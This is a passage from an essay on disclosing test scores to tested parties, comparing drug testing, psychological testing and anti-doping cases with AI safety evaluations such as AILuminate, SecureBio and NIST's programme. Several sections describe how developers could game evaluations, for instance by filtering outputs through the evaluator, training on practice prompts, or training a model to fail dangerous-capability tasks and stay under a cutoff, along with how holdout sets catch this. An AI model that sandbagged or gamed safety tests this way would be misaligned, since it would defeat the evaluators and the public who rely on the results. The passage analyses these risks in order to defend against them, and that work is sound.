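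Readers can also be wrong about what a number measures. A manager who saw that two employees had cannabis results of 16 and 400 ng/mL might conclude that the second had been far more intoxicated at work, although neither number measures intoxication. ISED advises AI evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, so that readers can interpret the results. Someone who quotes the number in a headline will probably leave out both.

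The risk that a score will be misread is a better reason to withhold it from the public or an employer than from the tested party. A person or company contesting a result has a strong reason to find out what the number means and can hire an expert to explain it. The tester can also print the uncertainty next to the score. Detroit Edison gave the union its raw scores and explained how it had calculated them, and nothing in the case suggests that the union misread them.

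### How MLCommons grades a chatbot

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is a useful test of the category-only position because MLCommons has tried to balance all these concerns. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot responds unacceptably to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. For each language, it has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test, with 1,000 per hazard in each set. MLCommons says it commissioned more than twice as many prompts as it needed and then split them so that developers could practise without seeing the official questions. It balanced the two sets so that a system should score about the same on both.

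MLCommons also keeps secret the details of its evaluator, the group of AI models that decides whether each response breaks the rules. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer could otherwise install the evaluator as a filter on its own chatbot. The filter would block every response that the evaluator judged to break the rules, and the chatbot would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. At the launch in December 2024, insideHPC reported that none of the tested models had had access to the evaluator or advance knowledge of the prompts.

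Most grades depend on the ratio of a chatbot's violation rate to that of the reference system, which combines two small open-weight models. The reference rate is the higher of those two models' rates, which guarantees that at least two small open models earn "Good" or better.

Suppose the reference breaks the rules on 2% of the 12,000 prompts, or 240 times. The grades then correspond to these counts:

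| Grade | Violations out of 12,000 |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | 13 to 120 |
| Good | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 720 or more |

"Excellent" is the only grade that does not depend on the reference. It requires 99.9% of responses to be free of violations, and Ghosh and colleagues wrote that no system then met this standard. MLCommons grades each hazard the same way, and with 1,000 prompts per hazard, an "Excellent" allows one violation.

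MLCommons also controls what vendors may say. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a vendor may publish only official results that MLCommons has already published. It can link to them or state the overall grade, along with the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date it retrieved the result. It may not compare the grade with results from other benchmarks or other versions of the same benchmark. Practice results are for internal use, and the vendor must label them as unofficial. The public table in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists each system's grade but no percentages.

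Some companies avoid a public grade. One MLCommons results page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers either prohibited the testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results. A company that can keep a bad grade off the page has less need to contest it than an employee who fails a drug test and cannot withhold the result.

### What vendors can work out

After the official test, a vendor receives only a grade report. MLCommons will not supply a log of the prompts that the system failed. The practice tests reveal much more, as MLCommons' *Technical Users* and its answers to common questions show:

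| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | What the vendor sees | May publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 10% of the practice set | Open source | Result for each prompt | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open source | Result for each prompt | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | Result for each prompt | No |
| Official | 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | Overall grade and hazard grades | Yes |

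(MLCommons says that vendors can see how individual prompts are classified in "the Demo or Practice Test", without distinguishing the online practice test from the offline one.)

The online practice test matters most here because it uses the official evaluator on the same kind of prompts. MLCommons calls it "a very close approximation to the official test". A vendor that can see each classification can count the violations to get a raw score, although on different prompts from those in the official test.

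That score would be a good guide to the official one. Suppose a chatbot commits 240 violations in the online practice test. If the two sets are equally hard and each prompt is an independent trial, the official count should fall between about 197 and 283 in 95% of cases. If the reference's count is also 240, the vendor can be confident that its chatbot is well inside "Good". If the practice count is 130, the official count should fall between about 99 and 161, and the vendor knows that "Very Good" is within reach. The practice test doesn't give the vendor the reference's score, but the reference models have open weights, so the vendor could in principle test likely candidates itself.

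In practice, MLCommons withholds AILuminate's raw score from the public much more than from the vendor. This is a reasonable way to limit misreading, and keeping the official prompts hidden protects the test for later use. But the arrangement does little to stop a vendor from learning how far its score has to move, which was the IRS's concern. MLCommons relies on rules to deal with that. It asks vendors not to train on the practice prompts because this could cause *overfitting*, where the chatbot does better on those prompts than on fresh ones of the same kind. Ghosh and colleagues add that MLCommons may exclude a system whose developer uses techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and can permanently ban systems for breaking its rules.

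The practice test could also help a vendor challenge a grade, because the evaluator makes mistakes. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider these false flags the largest source of error they have observed, but argue that comparing each system with the reference substantially reduces the problem, since the evaluator makes the same kind of mistake on both.

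The mistakes do not cancel completely, however. Suppose that the evaluator catches every real violation but also flags 1% of harmless responses:

| System | True rate | Measured rate | True grade | Measured grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0% | 1.99% | | |
| Chatbot A | 0.4% | 1.40% | Very Good | Good |
| Chatbot B | 3.2% | 4.17% | Poor | Fair |

The false alarms add about one percentage point to every rate, which pulls every ratio towards 1. Chatbot A really has 0.4 times as many violations as the reference, but the measured ratio is 0.7. Chatbot B benefits from the same error. And "Excellent" would be out of reach, because even a perfect chatbot would have a measured rate of 1%. (These error rates are invented, and the real ones may do less damage.)

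MLCommons tells vendors who disagree with a grade that it uses enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong judgments. More prompts do limit the effect of random mistakes, but they do not correct an evaluator that errs consistently in one direction. The developer of chatbot A could not discover this problem from the word "Good", but could discover it by reading the responses that the evaluator flagged in the practice test and finding that most were harmless. MLCommons invites vendors to email it with questions about an official score, and promises to investigate if the official and practice grades differ significantly. Chatbot A would probably get "Good" on both, so this promise would not help its developer.

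### Near misses

Hiding near misses affects people who rely on a pass as well as those who fail. In the example with a reference count of 240, one chatbot rated "Good" could have 121 violations, narrowly missing "Very Good", and another could have 359, narrowly avoiding "Fair". A buyer would see no difference between them, although the second had about three times as many violations.

Grades can be misread as easily as numbers. Two chatbots on either side of the boundary between "Good" and "Very Good" may be almost equally safe, even though the labels suggest a real difference. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band on a single result can span several grades. A percentage with its error band would show readers this uncertainty, which the grade alone hides.

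Detroit Edison's test had the same weakness. McGuinn told the U.S. Supreme Court that applicants below 10.3 had an 80% chance of failing in the job, so about one in five rejected applicants would have done it well. The label "not recommended" did not show which of them were the best prospects. The arbitrator who heard the union's grievance accepted that the test was valid, but concluded from the company's statistics that the cutoff was too high. He ordered the company to let applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3 show that they had other qualifications. Three of the ten were in that range, and the company promoted one of them.

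## The case for disclosure under conditions

Detroit Edison offered to show its test to a psychologist and to release named scores with each employee's consent, which fell between full disclosure and reporting only a category. The offer suggests that whether a tested party should see its score depends on who receives the score, when they receive it, how precise it is, what they may use it for, and whether the tester will use the same test again.

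For a model that passes 83 of 100 tasks when the cutoff is 80%, the conditions could be loose or strict:

| Condition | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the score | The developer and the public | An outside expert whom the developer hires |
| When | Together with the result | After the evaluator has replaced the tasks |
| How precise it is | 83% | "Too close to the cutoff to call" |
| What it may be used for | Anything | Disputing this result |
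| Whether the test will be used again | No | Yes, on the developer's next model |

A tester can choose who receives the score, when they receive it, how precisely it is reported and how it may be used. How strict these conditions need to be depends largely on whether the tester will use the test again, and that depends more on the cost of replacing the test than on the tester's preference.

The condition that testers most often overlook is how precisely they report the score, because they tend to think only of giving or withholding it. On a 100-task test with a cutoff of 80%, where scores from 73 to 87 are inconclusive, the evaluator could use three labels: clearly above, clearly below, and too close to call. A developer whose model scored 83 would learn that it has grounds to ask for more testing, but not that four fewer passes would put the model below the cutoff. However, a vague score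 is less useful for finding faults. If a model scored 74 because ten tasks were missing a file, its developer would also be told "too close to call" and would have no reason to look for the missing files.

### A fixed sample and a reusable test

An employee who learns from the laboratory that his urine contained 16 ng/mL of the cannabis residue THCA cannot lower that concentration, because the urine is already in a sealed bottle. He can use the number only to dispute what the laboratory did. However, a developer that learns its model passed 83 of 100 hacking tasks can change the model before the evaluator runs those tasks again.

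AI evaluations differ from drug tests when the evaluator plans to give the same tasks to the developer's next version, because showing the developer its score could affect the next result. The tested version of a model is as fixed as a bottle of urine. The developer can keep a copy, and a hash (a short code computed from the whole file) would show later whether anyone had altered it. If the two sides disagree only about whether that version passed, showing the developer its score cannot distort the answer.

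The employee who scored 16 may also have to give another sample within months, and the laboratory will use the same method and cutoff. Knowing his old score does little to help him pass, because the obvious way to lower it is to stop using cannabis, which is what the test is meant to encourage. He could try to dilute his urine, but laboratories check for that. By contrast, relabelling travel expenses or training a model to refuse a few hacking tasks lowers the score without changing what the tester cares about. Reusing a test is therefore a reason to keep scores secret mainly when the tested party can easily change the score and the tester has no good way to detect it.

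A tester that can retire a test after using it can disclose much more. An evaluator that wrote new tasks for every round could hand over the old ones, with the answer key and every result. But good tasks are expensive to write, and a developer that wants to release its model next month may not be able to wait for new ones. Some tasks are also never safe to publish. ISED gives the example of question-and-answer pairs on making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated such a dataset, perhaps publish invented examples, and share the contents only with vetted recipients.

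### Who learns what in a transport drug test

The US rules for testing transport workers, which lawyers call Part 40, show how detailed a conditional system can be. They cover truck drivers, aviation workers, train crews and others in safety-sensitive jobs. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, publishes them as *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2000).

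The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.97* requires the laboratory to send its results only to the medical review officer, the physician who checks them. The laboratory must include the concentration for a positive result. For an ordinary negative it reports only the word "negative", so even the physician does not learn whether the reading was 14 or zero.

The physician then has to interview the employee. eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process* requires the physician to tell him which drug he tested positive for, but not the concentration. For most drugs, the employee must then prove that he has a legitimate medical explanation, such as a prescription.

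In urine tests for morphine and codeine, the concentration determines who has the burden of proof. At 15,000 ng/mL or more, the employee must produce a medical explanation, and eating poppy seeds does not count as one. If the result is positive but below 15,000, the physician must find clinical evidence of unauthorised opiate use, such as recent needle tracks, or report the result as negative. (Neither rule applies if the laboratory also finds 6-acetylmorphine, a sign of heroin, which makes the result positive at any concentration.) If the physician tells an employee only that he is "positive for morphine", the employee does not know whether he has to produce a medical explanation.

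#### The employer and the treatment specialist

The employer normally learns nothing until the physician has verified the result. An employer with special permission to take staff off duty before then may hear that the laboratory has reported a problem, but not which drug it found. After verification, the employer learns that the result is positive and which drug was found. Section 40.163(g) forbids the physician to give "quantitative values" for drug tests to the employer's representative or to a company that runs the employer's testing programme.

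The ban keeps an employer from punishing a driver who tests at 400 more severely than one who tests at 16, since the number does not measure impairment. Part 40 treats alcohol differently. A confirmed breath test gives a concentration, and the employer must keep records of results of 0.02 or more for five years. Breath alcohol is much better evidence of impairment, so an employer is less likely to misuse the figure.

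The ban on sharing drug concentrations has an exception for the substance abuse professional, a specialist who evaluates employees after a violation and recommends education or treatment. If the specialist consults the physician, the physician must share the test information he has. The concentration is useful to the specialist because it gives some indication of how heavily a person has been using. The employer, who does not see the concentration, still decides whether to put the employee back to work.

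#### The employee's own records

An employee can get the score by asking for it. Section 40.329 requires the physician to supply copies of the employee's drug and alcohol test records within ten business days of a written request. The laboratory must do the same for its report and data package if the employee makes the request through the physician. Both may charge only what it costs to prepare and copy the records. The employee does not have to give a reason or have started a challenge.

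The records this right provides may arrive too late to help the employee decide whether to challenge the result. After verifying a positive, the physician must tell him that he has 72 hours to request a test of the second bottle of urine. If he asks for his records the same day and the laboratory takes the full ten business days, the data package will arrive about eleven days after that deadline. The physician may tell him the number over the phone, because the ban covers only disclosure to the employer and its agents, but section 40.135 does not include it in the list of what the physician must say.

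The delay harms the employee less than it might. Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.177* (2000), the second laboratory retests the urine without applying the cutoff, as is done for federal employees, so knowing his score would not help him much in deciding whether to request a retest. If the second laboratory does not find the drug, it must run further tests to try to find out why, and it may send some of the urine to a third laboratory.

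The data package is therefore the only way to check the concentration itself. The physician must ignore any test the employee arranges privately, but the employee can ask the physician to change the result if he finds proof of a laboratory mistake. An arbitrator may not overrule the physician's judgment that the employee had no medical explanation.

#### When the employee goes to court

Under Section 40.323, an employer can see an employee's raw score if the employee sues over a dismissal, files a grievance or claims unemployment benefits after a positive test. The employer may then use the employee's test information without consent, and the laboratory must provide the data package if the employer requests it for the case. The employer may give the information to the court or arbitrator only under a binding agreement that nobody except the parties will see it. It must also notify the employee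 in writing of what it releases.

This exception is hard to avoid. Without it, an employee whose concentration was 400 could tell an arbitrator that his result was borderline, and the employer would have no way to answer. But the exception also gives an employee a reason not to bring a case if he wants to keep his concentration from his employer.

The number can also be released without the employee's consent in a lawsuit brought by someone else. When a bus driver tests positive after a collision and an injured passenger sues, a court can order the employer to produce the result if it is relevant to who was negligent. Outside legal proceedings and a few official inquiries, a third party can receive a result only if the employee has signed a consent to release that particular information to that particular recipient. Part 40 prohibits blanket consent forms, such as one that would let an employer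 send all test results to any company where the employee later applies.

#### The secret part

Part 40 gives the employee access to the old sample but keeps the schedule of future tests secret. An employee who returns to a safety-sensitive job after a violation must take at least six unannounced tests in the first twelve months, and the specialist can order more over the following four years. The employer picks the dates and must avoid any pattern. Nobody may tell the employee how often the tests will come or when they will end. If he asks for the specialist's reports, the specialist must black out the testing plan.

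The schedule is worth hiding because, unlike the old score, it would help the employee evade a test. An occasional cannabis user may test positive for only a few days, so one who knew that the next test was three weeks away could smoke that evening and still pass. DOT lets the employee see information he needs for a dispute and withholds information that would mostly help him cheat. These are easy to separate in drug testing, but they may be the same in an AI evaluation, because a developer could use the list of failed tasks both to find a marking error and to train its model.

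### Scores and questions in psychology

Psychologists have a problem closer to the AI evaluator's, because they ask many people the same questions. The American Psychological Association (APA) addresses this in its ethics code by treating scores and questions differently.

Standard 9.04 covers "test data", which includes raw scores, the client's answers, and the psychologist's notes on what the client said and did during the test. If the client signs a release, the psychologist provides the data to the client or anyone else the client names, but may withhold it to protect someone from substantial harm or to prevent misuse or misrepresentation of the data or the test. Without a release, the psychologist provides the data only if the law or a court requires it. Standard 9.11 covers "test materials", such as manuals and questions, and requires psychologists to make reasonable efforts to keep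 them secure.

A person who disputes a psychologist's assessment therefore has a good claim to see the score but a weak claim to see the questions. The claim to an explanation is less secure than the claim to the score, because although psychologists normally have to explain results to the person they tested, Standard 9.10 exempts some work, including pre-employment screening and forensic evaluations, as long as the psychologist tells the person beforehand. People have strong reasons to contest these tests, and a table of scaled scores is not much use to someone who cannot interpret it.

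Scores are also hard to separate from questions on paper forms. If a client writes answers on a sheet that has the questions printed on it, Standard 9.04 counts those parts of the sheet as test data, so releasing the answers releases the questions. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Protecting Test Secure Information* is stricter and lists forms that show questions and answers among the materials to withhold from non-psychologists. The concern is that people who know a test's content can deliberately raise or lower their scores. Someone suing over a head injury, for example, might study a memory test to fail it convincingly.

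The APA is revising its code, and a December 2024 draft moves further towards conditional disclosure. It tells psychologists to limit access to test data when they are concerned about misuse or the validity of the data, and suggests agreements that specify the intended use, who else may see the data, and whether they may pass it on. It also mentions separating or blacking out the questions before releasing the answers. Neuropsychologists objected in the National Academy of Neuropsychology's *APA Ethics Code Revision March 2025* (2025) that the draft still did too little to protect test security. The public comment period ended in March 2025, and the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the "current draft" at the association's August 2026 convention.

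### What AI evaluators give developers

SecureBio, an independent evaluator that tests AI models for biosecurity risks, has published the terms on which it works. It reports a model's performance to the developer as overall summary statistics, so that the developer cannot "pinpoint and optimize on specific tasks". It does not share solutions or scoring information for the private tests it runs itself, and it forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. It also keeps holdout sets that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares each model's score on those with its score on the other tasks. Its tests contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help an evaluator discover whether a test has leaked onto the public internet.

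SecureBio shows developers its public reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information for it to remove. Developers cannot use this review to suppress bad results. SecureBio says it will publish corrections if it discovers errors, but its terms contain no procedure for a developer that thinks a score is wrong.

Such a developer could see from the aggregate score whether the result was close to a cutoff, but it would have to rely on SecureBio to notice any broken tasks. An employee who disputes a drug test can at least hire an expert to review the data package.

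ISED's guidance is more permissive and allows evaluators to give developers detailed findings. If an evaluator discovers a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), ISED suggests the evaluator could send it to the developer over a secure channel and leave it out of anything public.

The two approaches are compatible because they concern different kinds of finding. A jailbreak is a fault the developer ought to fix, and fixing it makes the model safer, at least against that attack. A question about a dangerous pathogen tests only a sample of what the model knows. A developer that learned which questions its model had answered correctly could train it to get those wrong without removing the rest of its knowledge. In either case, though, the evaluator can't reuse a test after sharing its details. Once the developer has blocked the reported jailbreaks, they no longer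 show how the model would cope with new ones, so the evaluator has to find more.

ISED does not discuss developers that dispute a result, and the details that help a developer fix its system may not help it challenge the result. A developer can work out what to fix from a list of successful jailbreaks, but it would also need the marking rules to show that the evaluator had counted harmless answers as successful attacks.

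#### Public scores on hidden data

NIST (2026), the US government's measurement and standards institute, takes almost the opposite approach to publicity from SecureBio. In July 2026 it announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme. Outside organisations contribute datasets and tasks, and developers submit models for testing without getting access to the data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that the first evaluations would start in August.

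The programme began with three image-analysis tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*:

| Subject | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

All three metrics measure error or its cost, so a lower score is better. Mean squared error, for example, averages the squares of the model's errors, so one large error counts for more than several small ones.

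Participants and the public can both learn how a model performed on each dataset and how it compares with other models on the same data. According to a road map from NIST (2026), the leaderboard will show each model's name, dataset, task, metric and score, with a measure of uncertainty. NIST also posts the name of the organisation that submitted the model. It protects the data so that no developer can train on it, and it does not promise participants item-level results.

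NIST describes no pass mark for these tests, so a developer has no pass or fail label to dispute, and little else depends on the score. NIST's *FAQs* caution that a result on so few datasets may not carry over to new data, and that a NIST report is not an endorsement. Publishing exact scores therefore seems reasonable. The decision would be harder if a regulator adopted the same tests and restricted models that scored on one side of a cutoff, because a developer that submitted several versions could see how far each change had moved its score towards the cutoff.

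### Can anyone check how a developer uses its score?

All these arrangements withhold some information and disclose other information on condition that the recipient does not misuse it. Withholding works even against a dishonest recipient, since a developer cannot train on an answer key it never received. A ban on training depends on the developer's honesty or on somebody catching violations.

It is difficult to catch a developer training its model to get under a particular score. Training happens on the developer's own computers, and developers constantly change their models for legitimate reasons. Suppose a model scores 83 in March and its successor scores 78 in June. The developer may have improved its safety training in general, or it may have aimed for a score below 80. An evaluator who sees only the two models cannot easily tell which.

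The transport rules also restrict how people use the score, but breaches are easier to detect than in AI evaluations. Few people receive an employee's concentration, and an employer that cites it as a reason for firing him reveals that it knows the figure. DOT can also inspect the facilities and records of employers, laboratories and physicians in the programme. An AI evaluator usually has a contract, which does not help much if the evaluator never learns of the breach.

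#### What a holdout set can catch

The holdout comparison is SecureBio's main check for developers that break the training ban. If a developer has trained its model on the tasks it has seen, the model's score should change on those tasks but stay about the same on the holdout tasks.

The check needs a lot of tasks to work well. Take a test on which a high score is a sign of danger, with 200 ordinary tasks and 100 holdout tasks of equal difficulty (the sizes are invented). The model is really capable of 85%, but the developer has trained it to fail some of the ordinary tasks, so that its expected score on those is 79%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

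√(0.79 × 0.21 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator would treat a gap as suspicious only if it exceeded about 9 points. The real gap is 6 points, so the measured gap would exceed 9 only about one time in four. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and the evaluator would catch the same developer more than nine times in ten.

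Honest developers would also fail this check about one time in twenty, because the two scores can differ by chance. If SecureBio accused a developer of training on SecureBio's test, the developer would have its own result to contest, and would want to see both scores and the number of tasks used to calculate them.

A larger holdout set does not help if a developer trains its model on the subject rather than on the particular tasks. If the developer teaches the model to refuse every question about viruses, the model will do worse on ordinary and holdout tasks alike, so no gap will appear between the two scores. SecureBio partly addresses this by asking developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. This should expose a skill hidden behind refusals, provided the developer agrees to supply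 such a version and it really lacks those safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its report.

SecureBio also states that its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a developer breaks its contract. This is plausible for misuse that requires the withheld solutions. It is a much weaker assurance against a developer using the aggregate score to decide when to stop training, because the developer must receive that score for the evaluation to be useful to it.

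#### Giving the details to someone else

An AI evaluator could reduce the problem by giving the details to an outside expert instead of the developer, so that less depends on what the developer does with them. Detroit Edison's offer of a psychologist worked the same way. For the model that scored 74 because of the missing files, the evaluator could give the tasks, transcripts and marking code to an expert whom both sides accept and who does no work on the developer's models. The expert would discover that files were missing and report that ten tasks were invalid. The evaluator would then rescore the model at 74 out of 90, or 82%, and the developer would have a corrected result without learning what the tasks were.

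A leak is still possible, but the evaluator would have one person to watch instead of a whole company. The arrangement also has a drawback for the developer, whose own engineers know the model best and might recognise at once that a strange failure came from the evaluator's software and not from the model. The expert cannot show them the transcript. He could describe the failure in general terms, or show them a similar task from outside the test, but a more exact description would reveal more of the test.

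## Whether the score changes the outcome of a challenge

If the argument for disclosure is right, tested parties who know their scores should win some challenges they would otherwise lose. Past rulings allow a partial check, because they record what the party knew and what persuaded the decision-maker. The information that decided a case could come from any of the five levels of disclosure: the category, the aggregate score, the score with its uncertainty and cutoff, the item-level results or data package, or the test items and method.

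### A skier's growth hormone test

In January 2011 a doping control officer took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals. A laboratory in Cologne reported that it contained synthetic growth hormone, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which overturned the ban in March 2013. Its award, *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, explains the test and the statistics behind it.

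The body releases growth hormone in pulses, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold, so the test uses a ratio instead. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of molecular forms in fairly stable proportions, while the drug consists of only one of them, so an injection raises that form's share. The laboratory measures the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. When it tests both of an athlete's samples, A and B, all four ratios must exceed the decision limits.

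| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision limit for men in 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu's A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu's B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |

Three of his ratios were at least 44% above the limit. The fourth was 19% above it and came from the same blood collection as the 3.07 ratio.

Veerpalu received his data package two days after his lawyer asked for it. His experts put technical questions to the laboratory. The laboratory found that it had printed one ratio upside down, and it sent a corrected page. Veerpalu argued that the officer had not recorded the temperature of the cool box, that the samples had waited too long, that the quality controls were poor, and that altitude or hard training could have raised his ratios. The arbitrators rejected all his arguments. The rules presumed that an accredited laboratory had done its work properly, so he had to prove a departure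 from the standards that could have caused the positive result.

His argument about the decision limits was different, because FIS had to prove that the test was reliable, including its limits. (FIS's own doping panel had declined to review a method approved by the World Anti-Doping Agency, WADA, so he could make little use of this argument until the appeal.)

#### How WADA set the limits

WADA wanted a specificity of 99.99%, meaning only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed the limits. It collected 300 samples for its first study, but many contained too little hormone to use. WADA also decided it could not combine its two ethnic groups, and it calculated the men's limits from the group with the higher ratios. That left 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

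The highest of 45 readings is typically at about the 98th percentile of the population. To find the 99.99% point, WADA had to assume a shape for the distribution and extend the curve far beyond its data. Suppose that clean athletes' ratios average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.23 (both figures are invented). Two common curves with that average and spread give these values:

| | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
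|---|---|---|
| 98% of clean athletes are below | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| 99.99% of clean athletes are below | 1.95 | 2.19 |

The gamma and lognormal curves almost agree over the range of the data but differ widely in the range where the limit must be set. A reading of 2.00 would be positive under the gamma curve and negative under the lognormal curve, and 45 readings would rarely be enough to tell which curve was right.

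WADA set the limits with a lognormal curve, then used a gamma curve in two larger studies meant to confirm them. It had a fair reason to switch, since the lognormal curve fitted the new data badly. But the arbitrators thought the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from the same data, so they did not accept the later studies as confirmation. They also thought the sample sizes were too small, especially for kit 2. And WADA had excluded some samples as suspicious without clearly documenting which ones or why, which matters because leaving out high readings tends to lower a limit.

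WADA's experts had told the arbitrators that they used the lognormal curve throughout. FIS disclosed the switch only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, in reply to the arbitrators' second set of questions. The arbitrators did not think anyone had tried to mislead them, but they ordered FIS to pay 10,000 Swiss francs towards Veerpalu's costs, partly because of the delay.

The decisive information was therefore about the method, the fifth level. A data package describes the analysis of one athlete's samples and would not have shown how WADA chose the limits. Veerpalu's score still mattered, because the arbitrators concluded that his B sample might be negative on kit 2, where the reading was 2.00. An athlete told only "positive" could also have challenged the limits, but would not have known that one of the four readings was much weaker than the rest.

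FIS lost because it had not proved that the limits were right, but the ruling did not clear Veerpalu of doping. The arbitrators accepted that the test itself was reliable and wrote that "many factors in this case" tended to indicate that he had taken growth hormone.

#### The new limits

Anti-doping bodies suspended routine growth hormone testing for more than a year. WADA (2014) then announced revised limits based on work by two independent teams of statisticians. Owen reported in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* that the men's limit rose from 1.81 to 1.84 for kit 1 and from 1.68 to 1.91 for kit 2.

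All four of Veerpalu's ratios exceed the new limits, so he would still have tested positive under the corrected test. But his margin on kit 2 of the B sample would have shrunk from 0.32 to 0.09. WADA's *Cilvēka augšanas hormona (hGH) izoformu diferenciālie imūntesti dopinga kontroles analīzēm* (2019), the Latvian edition of its rules for the test, includes a model laboratory report with a standard uncertainty of 0.19 for kit 2 near the limit, about twice the reduced margin. WADA tells laboratories not to add this uncertainty when applying the limit because, it says, its statisticians have already allowed for it.

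FIS's secretary general, Sarah Lewis, told FasterSkier that Veerpalu was like a driver who does 180 km/h where the limit is 120 and gets off because the speed camera might be inaccurate between 118 and 119. The comparison is reasonable for his A sample but poor for the reading of 2.00, which was much closer to the limit. It also puts the possible error in the measurement, which the arbitrators did not dispute. They doubted that WADA had set the limit correctly.

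### Higher readings under the same limits

Two other athletes, the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz and the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka, challenged positive results based on the 2010 limits, so their cases can show how much the size of the score mattered. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka* discusses both cases.

| Athlete | B sample, kit 2 | Distance above 1.68 | Challenge to the limits on appeal |
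|---|---|---|---|
| Veerpalu | 2.00 | 19% | Succeeded |
| Sinkewitz | 2.34 | 39% | Failed |
| Lallukka | 2.65 | 58% | Failed |

The arbitrators in Sinkewitz's case held that his ratios were too high for a "borderline situation" in which he might get the benefit of the doubt. They read the Veerpalu award as turning on the reading of 2.00. (They compared it with a limit of 1.81, which was the limit for the other kit, and so made it look closer than it was.)

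The difficulty with this reasoning is that nobody can say a reading is far above the limit without knowing where the limit should be. Two Finnish bodies accepted that objection and cleared Lallukka in 2013, even though three of his four ratios were well above Veerpalu's. The first wrote that comparing his values with unreliable limits was not enough, and that Finland's anti-doping agency needed scientific evidence that the true limits were at least close to the old ones.

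That evidence can come from expert judgment or from a new study. Sinkewitz's arbitrators asked the experts to set the limits aside and say whether the ratios showed doping. The German anti-doping agency's experts, who had long experience with such tests, said they clearly did. Sinkewitz's own experts said only that they could not rule out a false positive. In Lallukka's case, WADA produced the new study, which used 21,943 sets of results from athletes' blood, including 5,092 from men tested with kit 2. The study moved the limits slightly, but they were still far from his readings.

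The comparison supports the view that a score matters most near the cutoff. But it covers only three cases, and the arbitrators in Lallukka's case had better statistics than those in Veerpalu's.

### A cyclist with the raw data

The American cyclist Floyd Landis had more laboratory data than most athletes ever see, but he lost his challenge to a positive drug test. He won the 2006 Tour de France after a comeback on stage 17, and a French laboratory reported synthetic testosterone in the urine he gave on the day of that stage. One of the laboratory's two methods compares testosterone with epitestosterone, a related hormone, and the other measures carbon isotopes, which can show that testosterone came from outside the body.

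Landis took months to obtain the records. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA 2006 No. 30 190 00847 06 USADA vs Floyd Landis*, he requested documents in October 2006 and January 2007, and the arbitrators ruled on those requests in March 2007, two months before the hearing. He also asked for the raw electronic files from the isotope test to be reprocessed, and the arbitrators appointed an expert to help and observe.

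More testing also produced more evidence against him. His other seven samples from the Tour had passed under the first method. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Arbitration CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008), the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) asked to have their B samples tested with the isotope method. The arbitrators allowed it over Landis's objections, and four of the seven were positive.

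The first panel rejected the testosterone ratio charge against Landis because the laboratory had not carried out that test according to WADA's rules. But by two votes to one it found the isotope test accurate, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Landis banned for doping* reported, and that was enough for a two-year ban and the loss of his title. The dissenting arbitrator, Christopher Campbell, thought the laboratory's errors, undocumented steps and deleted data made all its results unreliable. Landis's lawyer made a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel strips Landis of his Tour de France title*, saying the majority had weighed each error separately and missed their combined effect.

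Landis appealed, and a new panel heard the case from the beginning. He asked it to decide 17 questions, including whether the laboratory's technicians had manipulated data and whether its instrument was working properly. In June 2008 the panel ruled against him unanimously. It judged the laboratory by the written international standard and refused to apply a stricter one. It also interpreted the rules on recording data as a safeguard against reworking results, not as a requirement that technicians document every step. 6abc's *Cyclist Floyd Landis Loses CAS Appeal* (2008) reports that he had to pay $100,000 towards USADA's legal fees, and that the panel criticised his witnesses for acting as advocates instead of scientists.

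Landis had information at the fourth level, the data package, and more of it than such a package normally contains. It exposed much questionable work, and the ratio charge was dismissed because of how the laboratory had carried out the test. But the result rested on two methods, and it stood because only one of them failed. Landis had also chosen a harder argument to win than Veerpalu's, because the presumption in the laboratory's favour covered most of what he attacked, whereas in Veerpalu's case FIS had to prove that WADA's limits were sound.

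### Breath tests with missing calibration records
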